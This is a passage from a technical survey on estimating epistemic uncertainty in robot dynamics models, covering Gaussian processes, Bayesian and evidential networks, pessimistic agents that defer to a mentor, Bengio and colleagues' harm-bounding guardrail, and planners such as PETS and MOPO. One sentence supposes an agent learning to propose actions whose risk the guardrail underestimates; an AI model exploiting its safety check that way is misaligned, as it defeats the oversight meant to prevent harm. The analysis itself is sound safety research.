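Particle methods are meant to bring ensembles closer to a posterior by training the members together and pushing them apart. Kaur compared several of these methods with an ordinary deep ensemble on small photographs. The ensemble classified 85.9% correctly, and the particle methods between 83.8% and 86.0%. The ensemble's disagreement on unfamiliar images was 1.88 times its level on ordinary test images. The ratio was 1.95 for Stein variational gradient descent, an established particle method, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

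### Gaussian processes

PILCO, an early model-based algorithm, uses a Gaussian process as its dynamics model. A Gaussian process places a prior on functions rather than on network weights. The engineer specifies how much the function can vary and how strongly its values at two inputs are correlated. Predictions follow the data where data exist and return to the prior elsewhere.

For a new input x*, the posterior variance of the function is

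$$k(x_*,x_*)-\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}\left(K+\sigma^2I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

The function k gives the prior covariance between the values at two inputs. K contains these covariances for every pair of training inputs, **k**\* contains those between the new input and each training input, and σ² is the noise variance. The formula does not include the recorded next states, so with fixed settings for k and σ², the epistemic uncertainty depends on where the robot collected data but not on the outcomes it recorded there.

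On the dry floor, suppose the prior standard deviation is 1,000 mm, the noise is 10 mm and all 1,000 observations have the same input. The posterior variance is then

$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{1000^2}+\frac{1000}{10^2}}\approx 0.1\text{ mm}^2$$

The standard deviation is 0.3 mm whether or not one of the observations was a fall. A fall only moves the predicted height change from 0 to −1 mm.

Engineers usually refit the settings to the data. After one fall, the fitted noise would rise to about 33 mm and the epistemic standard deviation to about 1 mm, as in the bootstrapped ensemble. But PILCO's model uses the same noise for every input, so the increase would not show where the robot fell.

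A Gaussian process is more useful on the first wet tile. If the prior correlation between the wet tile and the dry floor is ρ, the remaining standard deviation is about 1,000√(1 − ρ²) mm. With no correlation, the model is as uncertain as before it saw any data, and with a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation is 141 mm. Long training cannot remove this uncertainty, whereas weight decay can remove an ensemble's disagreement.

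But the engineer still has to choose ρ. The wetness reading was zero at every training step, so the data contain no evidence about how much it matters. Like ensemble disagreement, the warning indicates that a situation is new, not that it is dangerous.

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023) note another limitation in *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The computation grows with the cube of the number of transitions, so going from 1,000 transitions to 16,000 multiplies the work by 4,096. PILCO also replaces the prediction after each step with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance. If a robot could either keep walking or fall, this merges the two outcomes into one wide peak.

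### Approximating a posterior over network weights

Engineers approximate the posterior of a Bayesian neural network in several ways. A Laplace approximation trains one network and fits a Gaussian around its final weights, wider in directions where the loss changes slowly. A variational approximation searches a simple family of distributions, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, for the member closest to the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training and uses the spread of the predictions to estimate uncertainty.

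The choice of approximation can matter a great deal. In the synthetic test by Jiménez and colleagues, the Laplace and variational estimates differed widely.

A variational approximation also depends on how its distance from the true posterior is measured. *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016) uses a family of measures controlled by a parameter α. As α approaches 0, the method becomes standard variational Bayes, which tends to fit one peak of the posterior, while at 1 or above the approximation tends to cover the whole posterior. If the posterior has one peak where a fall is due to chance and another where the tile's edge causes it, standard variational Bayes may keep only one explanation and produce a low uncertainty estimate.

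In later tests, Depeweg and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, as the gold standard. They found that setting α = 1 separated the two kinds of uncertainty in much the same way, but that lower values, including standard variational Bayes, did not.

A more basic problem with dropout is that its variance depends heavily on the dropout rate and the size of the network, as Huang and colleagues note. If the engineer collects twice as many transitions of the same kind, the posterior variance should roughly halve. But the average training loss hardly changes, so with the same dropout rate and weight decay, the trained network and the spread of its predictions hardly change either.

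*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) reports dropout uncertainty for ANYmal D, the robot in Singh's tests. After a short warm-up, the typical uncertainty two steps into a rollout was 0.083 at a dropout rate of 10%, 0.179 at 40% and 0.385 at 80%. The robot and the data were the same each time, but part of the increase could reflect less accurate predictions at high dropout rates.

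### Why an exact posterior can miss the fall

Even a perfect approximation would not help on the dry floor if the network assumed Gaussian noise. With a weak prior and 1,000 observations at the same input, the posterior for the noise variance has a relative standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1000}}\approx 4.5\%$$

After one fall, the noise variance would be 1,099 mm², give or take 49 mm², so the posterior would contain almost no uncertainty about the noise. In the typical bootstrapped ensemble described earlier, the members' predicted variances ranged from 100 to 2,096 mm².

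The Gaussian model treats 1,000 observations as ample evidence about the variance, although one observation, the fall, accounts for 91% of that variance. The bootstrap reveals this dependence because some of its samples don't include the fall. After one fall, a bootstrapped ensemble can therefore give a clearer warning than an exact Bayesian method with the same noise model.

The posterior is correct if the noise is Gaussian, but on the dry floor it is not. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the candidate models, so it cannot add a two-peaked model that the engineer left out.

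### Networks with a random input

One way to include such models is to give the network a random input. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, study networks of the form

$$s'=f(s,a,z;W)+\varepsilon$$

where W is the set of uncertain weights, ε is ordinary Gaussian noise and z is a new random number at every step. Because z passes through the network, a smooth distribution of z can produce an outcome with two separate peaks.

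For the dry floor, let z follow a standard normal distribution. The network could predict a drop of 1,000 mm whenever z exceeds 3.09 and an ordinary step otherwise, so a drop would occur on 1 step in 1,000. Uncertainty about the weights then makes this threshold uncertain. With a threshold of 2.88, the robot would fall on 0.2% of steps, and with 3.29, on 0.05%. The model can represent both the randomness of falls and the engineer's uncertainty about how often they happen.

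Depeweg and colleagues tested the idea on 750 synthetic points. At each input, the outcome followed a sine wave or a cosine wave with equal probability, and most inputs lay on the left. The network learned both possible outcomes. Its predicted noise was nearly symmetric about the point where the waves cross, as it should be, while its epistemic uncertainty was highest on the right, where data were scarce.

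Both peaks in this test were common. If a fall occurs once in 1,000 steps, the training data from those steps contain only one example of the second peak, and an accident-free record contains none. Without an example, any predicted possibility of a fall has to come from the prior over the weights. A standard prior, with an independent Gaussian for each weight, contains no specific information about drops of 1,000 mm.

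The random input also makes training harder. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, show that a network can shift part of its explanation from the weights to z without fitting the training data any worse. For a single unit with output W(x + z), any nonzero number C gives an alternative with exactly the same output:

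$$\hat W=\frac{W}{C},\qquad \hat z=(C-1)x+Cz$$

For example, let W = 10, x = 1 and z = 0, so the output is 10. With C = 0.5, the weight W becomes 20 and the random input z becomes −0.5, and the output is still 10. But z averages zero on a new step, so the alternative predicts 20 instead of 10.

More data may not rule out the alternative. Yacoby and colleagues prove that, for a one-unit network under certain conditions on the inputs, the most probable combination of weight and random inputs stays wrong however much data the network receives. This holds for any bounded prior on the weight. In practice, models trained with standard variational methods often predicted poorly and gave inaccurate uncertainty estimates. Yacoby and colleagues add terms to the training objective that keep z independent of x and close to its intended distribution. This improved results on synthetic and real data.

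### Comparisons in dynamics models

Published comparisons of these methods mostly measure reward or prediction error. Depeweg and colleagues (2016) trained policies inside different dynamics models and measured the rewards in three tasks. One was Wet-chicken, the noisy system from the first section, which represents a boat near a waterfall. The others were controlling a gas turbine and an industrial benchmark. Rewards closer to zero are better.

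| Dynamics model | Wet-chicken | Gas turbine | Industrial benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-input network, α = 0.5 | −2.37 | −0.41 | −174.2 |
| Random-input network, α = 1 | −2.42 | −0.55 | −171.1 |
| Random-input network, variational Bayes | −2.67 | −0.45 | −180.2 |
| Ordinary network | −2.71 | −0.65 | −183.5 |
| Gaussian process | −3.05 | −0.64 | −285.2 |

On the wet-chicken benchmark, variational Bayes did little better than an ordinary network, so using a Bayesian method was not enough to improve results much. The Gaussian process did worst on two tasks. The comparison did not include an ensemble.

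Depeweg and colleagues later compared how well such models predict test outcomes on wet-chicken. When they selected new data for both models by total uncertainty, the random-input network reached the log-likelihood of 0.57 given in the first section, and a Gaussian process reached −3.22. This is strong evidence that the form of the noise matters. However, a boat that explores at random probably goes over wet-chicken's waterfall many times, so the test measures how well a model learns a common two-peaked outcome rather than whether it detects a rare hazard.

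Huang and colleagues combined dropout with a PETS-style ensemble. They report higher returns than related model-based methods on simulated control tasks, and more than double the average return on a real robot arm. The method also changes the training loss and filters predicted noise out of rollouts, so the results do not isolate the effect of dropout. Filtering noise could be harmful on the dry floor, where the first fall affects the model mainly by widening its predicted noise.

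Zymla and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout more directly. They trained a recurrent model of ANYmal D on its own rollouts and stopped each rollout when epistemic uncertainty crossed a threshold. With an ensemble, training used 72% fewer rollout steps than with a fixed length of 32 steps, and prediction error over 32 steps was 0.288 instead of 0.314. With dropout, the stopping rule clearly responded to uncertainty only at a dropout rate of 80%. At lower rates, most rollouts stopped at the minimum of four steps.

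A fixed length of eight steps gave an even lower 32-step error, 0.274, at similar cost. Over 160 steps, the ensemble had the lower error, 0.389 compared with 0.458. The researchers prefer the ensemble because dropout adds another sensitive setting. Their data start with random behaviour and record terminations, so the data probably include falls, but the reported errors are averages over all transitions. None of these comparisons measures how well a method detects rare hazards.

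### Guarding against the worst plausible model

In the two-model example, the average risk is 0.027%, but one plausible model has a risk of 0.1%. A worst-case rule uses the more dangerous model instead of the average, even if that model is less probable.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that works this way. It ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of these models. Because such an agent avoids exploring, it can also hand a decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. It does so if the mentor seems likely to get much more reward, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

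Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is one of a countable set of models, with a prior probability above zero, and that the mentor's policy is also one of the candidate policies. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its requests for help become vanishingly rare.

Their safety result concerns an event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, unless the mentor chooses the action, is at least

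$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world μ. The proof uses a cautionary model that matches the true world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. The constant c_E is the prior probability of this model divided by that of the true world.

Until E happens, both models predict the data equally well, so no amount of data can rule out the cautionary one. If β is high enough, the cautionary model stays among those the agent considers. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or asks the mentor. The designer does not need to describe E, as long as a program can recognise it within the time and memory limits that define the set of models.

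If the robot can see the tiles, stepping onto a wet one is such an event. A sufficiently pessimistic robot would let its mentor take the first step onto a wet tile, even if the tile were harmless. This protects the robot better than ensemble disagreement does, because training cannot remove the cautionary model.

The guarantee offers much less protection against a random fall. Cohen and Hutter define an event by the history and the chosen action, before that action's outcome. A fall appears only in the next observation, when the robot is already on the ground. Every action then has a worst-case value of zero, so the robot calls its mentor, which satisfies the theorem but does not prevent the fall.

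If the engineer instead defines the event as choosing a step that carries a risk of falling, then the event already happened on the robot's first step on the dry floor, because every step there carries that risk. The agent can still take the risk into account when it compares expected rewards, but the theorem no longer implies that it will stay off the floor.

### A bound on the probability of harm

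*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that rejects any proposed action for which a plausible theory of the world gives harm too high a probability. This rule suits random hazards better because it limits the probability of harm.

One Bayesian method for independent data from one fixed distribution chooses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, the probability of harm this theory predicts is at least as high as the true probability. The result does not specify how much data is enough, and an agent whose behaviour changes as it learns does not collect independent data from one fixed distribution.

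Their other result covers changing behaviour. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among those it kept. With probability at least 1 − δ, this is never below the true probability, at any time or for any action, provided that

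$$\alpha<\delta\,P(i^*)$$

where P(i\*) is the prior probability of the true theory.

Suppose the robot actually falls on 0.1% of steps, and the engineer considers three equally likely theories, in which it falls on 0%, 0.1% or 1% of steps. After 1,000 safe steps, the theories' posterior probabilities are 73%, 27% and 0.003%. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. With α = 0.016, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and correctly estimates the risk at 0.1%.

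It would give the same result on a floor where the robot never falls, since the record would be identical. An engineer who allows a risk of at most 0.05% per step would therefore keep the robot off both floors.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions. Each action has an unknown average reward, and an unusually high reward causes an explosion that ends the episode. The agent considers 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005.

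Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 1 rarely rejected an action, and the agent died often. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

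The risk limit on each action also matters, because even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths when the limit was 10% per step. If every step carried that risk, 93% of 25-step episodes would end in an explosion. These hazards are far more frequent than the robot's falls, so the game tests how conservative the guardrail is more than how well it detects rare events.

### How much prior weight the true model needs

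Both guarantees weaken as the prior probability of the true model falls. Suppose the theory that the risk is 0.1% starts with a probability of one in a million, and the other two theories split the rest equally. If the engineer keeps α at 0.016, then after 1,000 safe steps the guardrail retains only the theory in which the robot never falls, so it estimates the risk as zero.

To restore the 95% guarantee, α must be below 0.00000005. The guardrail then keeps all three theories and estimates the risk at 1%, ten times the true value. A low prior on the true theory therefore means either losing the guarantee or making the robot very cautious. If the prior gives the true theory no weight, as when every theory assumes an accident-free floor, no positive α satisfies the condition.

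Cohen and Hutter's bound has the same weakness. If the true world has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and the cautionary model's prior is a thousandth of that, c_E w(μ) is one in a million. A 99% guarantee then requires β to be at least 99.999999%. If β is 95%, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

They reply that the agent can first watch its mentor and use the resulting posterior as its new prior, which could make w(μ) quite large. That helps, but the mentor's safe steps do not change c_E, because the true world and the cautionary model predict them equally well. Even if w(μ) were close to 1, a c_E of 1 in 1,000 would still require a β of about 99.999%.

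Adding theories makes it more likely that the true one is among them, but spreads the prior more thinly. The engineer can give extra weight to theories that include falls, as the reasoner's prior did. The guarantee then depends on knowledge of the hazard from outside the robot's record.

### The cost of computation

The game had only 1,024 theories, few enough to update the probability of each one. A neural network can represent too many theories for this. Cohen and Hutter describe their agent as tractable only when the set of models is very simple.

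According to Bengio and colleagues, estimating the posterior and searching it for a cautious theory are open problems. They suggest training a neural network to do this quickly, but the network would make its own errors. An agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates, which would be another form of model exploitation.

Taking the most pessimistic prediction from an ensemble is a substitute that requires less computation. Even if the members were posterior samples, an ensemble of five would have only a 0.5% chance of including a theory with a posterior probability of 1 in 1,000. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 members. Ordinary ensemble members are not posterior samples, and after 1,000 safe steps even their most pessimistic prediction gives no warning.

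## Do evidential networks detect rare hazards better?

An evidential network estimates both noise and epistemic uncertainty in a single pass, without an ensemble or weights sampled from a posterior. It outputs a distribution over possible means and variances rather than a single mean and variance. Training lowers the network's confidence where its errors are large, so one fall on the familiar dry floor can raise its estimate of epistemic uncertainty, whereas in an ensemble the fall mostly raises the noise estimate. This could help detect rare hazards, but ordinary noise lowers confidence in the same way.

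### Virtual observations

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, introduced the method for continuous quantities such as the robot's change in height. They assume that the outcome is Gaussian with an unknown mean μ and variance σ². The network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which define a normal-inverse-gamma distribution over the two unknowns:

$$\sigma^2\sim\text{Inverse-Gamma}(\alpha,\beta)\qquad\qquad \mu\sim\mathcal{N}\left(\gamma,\frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right)$$

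The predicted mean is γ. The other two quantities of interest are

$$\text{expected noise}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}\qquad\qquad \text{uncertainty about the mean}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The uncertainty about the mean is the expected noise divided by ν. This makes ν a count of virtual observations, because averaging ν real measurements would also divide their variance by ν.

In exact Bayesian updating, ν rises by one with every observation, whatever the outcome. With almost no prior, ν is 1,000 after 1,000 steps on the dry floor, with or without a fall. A fall increases only β, so exact updating treats it as noise, just as the ensemble does.

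An evidential network computes all four numbers for any input with a learned function rather than from such counts, so the numbers depend on the training loss.

### What one fall does to the loss

Averaging the Gaussian over all the means and variances gives a Student-t distribution with 2α degrees of freedom. For an observed next state s′, Amini and colleagues minimise

$$-\log \text{St}\left(s';\ \gamma,\ \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha},\ 2\alpha\right)+\lambda\,|s'-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$$

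The first term measures fit, and its second argument is the squared width of the distribution. The second term penalizes the total evidence, 2ν + α, in proportion to the error, with a weight λ that the engineer chooses. According to Amini and colleagues, a weight of zero makes the network overconfident, and a very high weight inflates its uncertainty.

With the first term alone, the Student-t that best fits 999 ordinary steps and one fall has about 6.5 degrees of freedom and a width of 9 mm. Because its heavy tails accommodate the fall, its variance is only about 113 mm², compared with 1,099 mm² for a Gaussian. The fall therefore raises total uncertainty less than it does in an ordinary probabilistic network. Even with its heavy tails, the Student-t gives a drop of 1,000 mm a probability of only a few in a trillion.

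The penalty responds more strongly to the fall. The fall has an error of about 1,000 mm and an ordinary step averages 8 mm, so the fall pushes the evidence down about 125 times as hard as one ordinary step. But the other 999 steps have a combined error of about 8,000 mm, so the fall increases the total push by only an eighth. If the network generalises from the fall only to the 100 most similar steps, the push on the evidence for those steps roughly doubles.

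This response alone does not count as detecting falls, because the penalty cannot distinguish a floor where the robot falls from a slightly bumpier one where it doesn't. The average error would be the same on a floor without falls if ordinary steps had a standard deviation of 11.2 mm instead of 10 mm.

Low evidence is a fair description if the fall has a cause that the network has not learned, such as a foot on the edge of a tile, because more data could then correct the prediction. If the fall is random, the engineer does not know how often it happens, but ν describes knowledge of the average height change, which the record already determines to within about 1 mm. The penalty also stays the same as evidence accumulates. After ten falls in 10,000 steps, the average error per step is unchanged, although the engineer knows the risk much better. A constant penalty might suit an alarm, since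 a bootstrapped ensemble would almost certainly no longer be split by then, but it treats random noise as a lack of knowledge.

### Parameters that the data cannot identify

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, show that the data do not determine ν at all. The Student-t depends on ν and β only through its width, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. For the record with one fall, all these settings fit equally well:

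| Virtual observations ν | Expected noise | Uncertainty about the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113 mm² | 0.1 mm² |
| 1 | 56 mm² | 56 mm² |
| 0.01 | 1 mm² | 112 mm² |

The penalty favours the smallest ν regardless of the data, so a network that minimised the loss exactly would push ν to zero on every floor where it makes any error, whether or not falls occur there.

In practice, training stops earlier. Meinert and colleagues repeated a test from the original paper with 1,000 points from a cubic curve and 50 separately trained networks. As Amini and colleagues had found, the uncertainty about the mean was large outside the range of the data. The noise estimate, however, peaked at a standard deviation of about 0.7, although the true value was 3. The Student-t width was close to 3, so the networks had learned the total uncertainty but divided it wrongly between noise and uncertainty about the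 mean.

The researchers traced the values of ν to the speed of learning. The penalty pushed ν lower where errors took longer to shrink, and the errors in the first few passes through the data largely determined its final value. They conclude that evidential regression uses slow convergence as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, so only relative differences in its estimates are meaningful.

Another of their tests resembles a rare hazard. The correct value is a pulse, equal to 1 inside a window 0.005 wide and 0 everywhere else, with noise ten times larger to the right of the window's centre than to the left. If the 1,000 training points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about five lie in the window. The network fitted the pulse poorly, so epistemic uncertainty should be high there. With the original loss, however, some of the noise on the right was counted as epistemic uncertainty, which made that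 estimate lopsided. The noise estimate also rose near the pulse.

### Can a loss teach a network what it does not know?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) raise a more general objection in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. They study networks that predict a distribution over probabilities, for instance over the robot's risk of falling. A network can learn the risk from records of falls and safe steps, because a wrong estimate fits the outcomes badly. But the records contain no examples of the correct distribution over risks. That distribution represents a state of knowledge, and Bengs and colleagues argue that it requires a prior.

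A common loss for evidential networks is the ordinary loss averaged over risks drawn from the predicted distribution. If the ordinary loss is convex, as the logarithmic loss is, this average is never lower than the loss at the mean risk, so the network minimizes it by putting all its weight on one value. After one fall in 1,000 steps, it would predict a risk of 0.1% with no uncertainty, and after ten safe steps it would predict a risk of zero with no uncertainty.

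Adding a penalty for straying from a prior prevents this collapse, but its weight then controls the answer. Bengs and colleagues cite a result by which the Bayesian posterior minimises the summed loss plus one Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. Evidential training usually adds the divergence at every example instead. With the logarithmic loss, a uniform prior and k falls in N steps, the best distribution is then

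$$\text{Beta}\left(1+\frac{k}{\lambda N},\ 1+\frac{N-k}{\lambda N}\right)$$

The total evidence added to the prior is 1/λ, however long the record. With λ = 0.01, an accident-free record counts as 100 safe steps, so the mean risk is 1.0% whether the robot has taken ten steps or a million.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, call this kind of limit an "uncertainty budget". Their reference distribution, like that of Jiménez and colleagues, comes from retraining an ordinary network on redrawn data. They prove that the losses without a penalty have either many equally good solutions or one that is completely certain. With the usual penalties, there is always a setting of λ that gives a distribution different from the reference. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning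 a Mirage?* (2024) shows that, for the averaged loss, this mismatch occurs for any given λ.

Jürgens and colleagues trained a network to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from 100, 500 or 1,000 examples, and redrew the data 100 times to estimate the reference distribution. The evidential estimates differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data, and trying values of λ from 0 to 0.5 did not help much. Forty networks trained on identical data with the yes-or-no version of Amini and colleagues' loss, without a penalty, gave widely different values for the evidence. In the comparison by Jiménez and colleagues, the evidential estimate also departed from the reference, rising with more data while the reference fell.

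The reference would be very informative on the dry floor. If researchers could redraw the 1,000-step record many times and train a network on each new record, about 37% of the networks would predict no risk of a fall, about 37% would predict a risk of 0.1%, and the rest would predict a higher risk. But redrawing the record requires access to the true source of the data, and a single accident-free record cannot substitute for that access.

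### Replies and repairs

The main defence of evidential networks is that many uses only need to rank inputs by uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues accept that evidential methods do well at spotting unfamiliar inputs, and suggest that the scores may reflect how densely the training data cover a region. Meinert and colleagues consider the method valuable when high uncertainty only triggers a fallback, such as human supervision. This supports using the method on the first wet tile more than on the dry floor, which the data cover densely.

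Meinert and colleagues also propose dividing each error by the predicted width before applying the penalty, so that ordinary noise no longer lowers the evidence. A version of this change made the epistemic estimate symmetric in the pulse test. It could also help detect the fall. If the width stays at 9 mm and the penalty squares the scaled error, the fall adds about ten times as much to the penalty as the other 999 steps together, while a uniformly bumpier floor leaves the average penalty unchanged. However, the version tested on the pulse replaces the Student-t with a Gaussian. On the dry floor, a Gaussian that widens to 33 mm brings the average squared scaled error back to 1 and removes the difference between the floors.

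The researchers say that their changes do not fix the underlying ambiguity. In their tests on depth estimation from photographs, the original epistemic estimate was almost the same as the Student-t width, which normally measures noise. Their cleaner estimate, based on ν alone, was less useful.

*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) fixes a different fault. Where predicted uncertainty is high, the gradient shrinks to zero and the network stops learning from the examples there. If falls at tile edges lowered the evidence that far, the network might never learn their cause. An extra term in the loss restores the gradient. How to interpret the uncertainty estimates remains an open question, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a review, warns that the epistemic part may not vanish even with infinite data.

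### Comparisons with ensembles

Amini and colleagues compared their evidential network with ensembles of five networks on nine standard regression datasets. The evidential network had the better average log-likelihood on seven and similar prediction errors overall, and it took about a quarter of the time. The likelihood scores the whole predicted distribution, so these results are weak evidence of whether the network divides its uncertainty correctly. Part of the gain may come from the distribution's Student-t shape, which also gave the best likelihoods in the dynamics experiments by Seitzer and colleagues.

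Molecular simulation is a closer parallel to rare hazards, because a simulation may run for a long time before a molecule makes a rare but important change of shape. Neural networks in these simulations predict the forces between atoms. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) covers evidential regression as one way to estimate the uncertainty of such networks. An earlier comparison gives its finding in its title, *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials does not consistently outperform model ensembles* (2023). Single networks may still do better in particular cases, but this finding gives an engineer no general reason to replace an ensemble.

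### An evidential world model

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, build evidence into latent world models such as DreamerV3, whose latent state consists of discrete categories. For each latent variable, the model outputs an amount of evidence for every category. If the total is S and the prior has weight W, usually 2, the model's doubt is

$$u=\frac{W}{W+S}$$

The prediction spreads a share u of the probability evenly across all categories and divides the rest in proportion to the evidence. Standard DreamerV3 does something similar but fixes the share at 1%, as if each transition were backed by 198 observations, including transitions absent from its training data.

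Wen and colleagues address the criticisms by proving that fitting the outcomes does not determine the total evidence and by adding a penalty that removes evidence the fit does not need. If each state-action pair had its own parameters and a fixed target, doubt would be 1 for pairs the agent had never tried and close to the correct Bayesian value for the others. A real network shares parameters between states, and its target is the model's own estimate after it receives the next image, so the proof does not guarantee these values in practice.

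Even the ideal version would not detect the random fall, because with exact counting, doubt after N visits is W/(W + N), whatever happened on those visits. Whether the robot fell once, ten times or never in a thousand steps on the dry floor, the doubt is 0.2%, which the model raises to its minimum of 1%.

The method did well in the experiments, which tested novelty detection. In one test, the researchers trained agents in a maze and then opened a sealed room whose walls looked familiar. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing images of the new room from images of the old maze. The latent ensemble has five prediction heads, and the last column gives results for an evidential head added after the model was trained.

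| World model | Doubt | Latent ensemble | Added evidential head |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

On DreamerV3, three independently trained models scored 0.21, so their disagreement was usually lower in the new room than in the old maze. The added evidential head did no better overall than the latent ensemble. This suggests that the gain came from retraining the whole world model rather than from the evidential output alone.

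A second test replaced the agent's actions with random ones during imagined rollouts. Doubt rose by a larger factor than any alternative signal in all 16 combinations of model and task. On the cheetah task with DreamerV3, it rose 2.33-fold, compared with 1.04-fold for the latent ensemble. This ratio is a weak basis for comparison, because a signal with a high but steady baseline can rise by only 4% and still distinguish random actions from the agent's own well.

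Wen and colleagues also accumulate doubt over a rollout by multiplying the trust in successive steps, where trust is roughly 1 − u. If doubt is 40% at steps 3 and 4 and minimal elsewhere, trust drops to 0.37 and stays there. When a rollout passes through a doubtful step and then returns to familiar states, a planner would therefore still have a warning that one-step disagreement would lose.

Their test on falls is the closest to the robot's problem. The alarm sounded before each of 20 consecutive falls by the simulated cheetah, a median of four steps ahead, while the entropy of the same predictions gave no warning. But the test did not include an ensemble, count false alarms, or vary how often falls occurred in the training data. An alarm several steps ahead suggests that the cheetah was already in an unusual posture, which would make these falls more like the wet tiles than the dry floor.

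In Crafter, a survival game, the agent used trust to choose among eight imagined futures at every step. It died 3.80 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 4.08 for the same model without trust, a 7% reduction. This shows a modest benefit from using trust but does not show an advantage over disagreement.

Evidential estimates also guide learning without a world model. In *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues, 2026), the agent stores a second copy of a transition when the epistemic uncertainty is high and the reward is positive, so that it trains on that transition more often. This agent beat two earlier uncertainty-based agents on most of the five arcade games tested. However, it would never store a second copy of a fall that brought a penalty.

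These studies do not show how an evidential network responds to a hazard that appears once in its data. A direct test would train evidential networks and bootstrapped ensembles on the same records of the dry floor, with zero, one and ten falls. It would also need a bumpier floor without falls, because a network that responded equally to both would be detecting large errors rather than the hazard.

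## What happens when a planner or safety filter acts on disagreement?

An uncertainty estimate can prevent falls only if a planner or safety filter uses it. Some algorithms lower the reward of uncertain steps, some forbid those steps, and some stop the rollout before it reaches them. The choice of method determines which hazards the robot avoids and how much reward it gives up.

### Averaging weakens a warning

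PETS scores a plan by its average reward over 20 particles, so if one member of five predicts a fall, that prediction gets a fifth of the weight. Whether the planner then avoids the fall depends on the rewards. Suppose a detour earns 10 and a shortcut earns 13, but one member predicts that the shortcut ends in a fall with a reward of 0. The shortcut averages 0.8 × 13 = 10.4, so the planner takes it. If a fall has a reward of −100 instead, the shortcut averages −9.6 and the planner takes the detour. Ordinary averaging therefore gives some protection when the engineer assigns falls a large negative reward, but only against falls that at least one member predicts.

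Rare outcomes add a sampling problem. Suppose every member reproduces the dry floor perfectly, including its 1 in 1,000 risk of a fall. The probability that at least one of 20 particles falls on a given step is

$$1-0.999^{20}\approx 2\%$$

Over a 30-step plan, the chance that at least one particle falls is 45%, and a single fallen particle counts for only a twentieth of the average. Among 400 plans with the same risk, about 220 would contain no sampled fall. The search would favour those plans, although they are no safer than the others.

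Using more particles would make the result depend less on chance, but only if the model can produce a fall. If each ensemble member predicts a single Gaussian, the planner will never sample a 1,000 mm drop, even when the record includes one fall.

### MOPO: a penalty on predicted noise

In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) address offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. They train a policy inside an ensemble, using a reduced reward:

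$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\max_i\lVert\Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F$$

Here Σᵢ is the covariance that member i predicts for the next state, the norm expresses its size as one number, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The robot's height is a single dimension, so its penalty is λ times the largest variance any member predicts.

With an accident-free record, this variance is about 100 mm² on the dry floor. With one fall in the record, it is 2,096 mm² in the typical bootstrap split. If λ is 0.01 per mm² and an ordinary step earns 10, the penalized reward drops from 9 to −11, and the policy will avoid the floor if it has a better alternative. MOPO can therefore avoid a hazard that the ensemble has modeled as noise, even though the members' means barely differ. Taking the maximum variance across members helps, because only one member needs to have trained on the fall.

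After ten falls in 10,000 steps, the members' disagreement has almost vanished, but the largest predicted variance is still roughly 1,500 mm².

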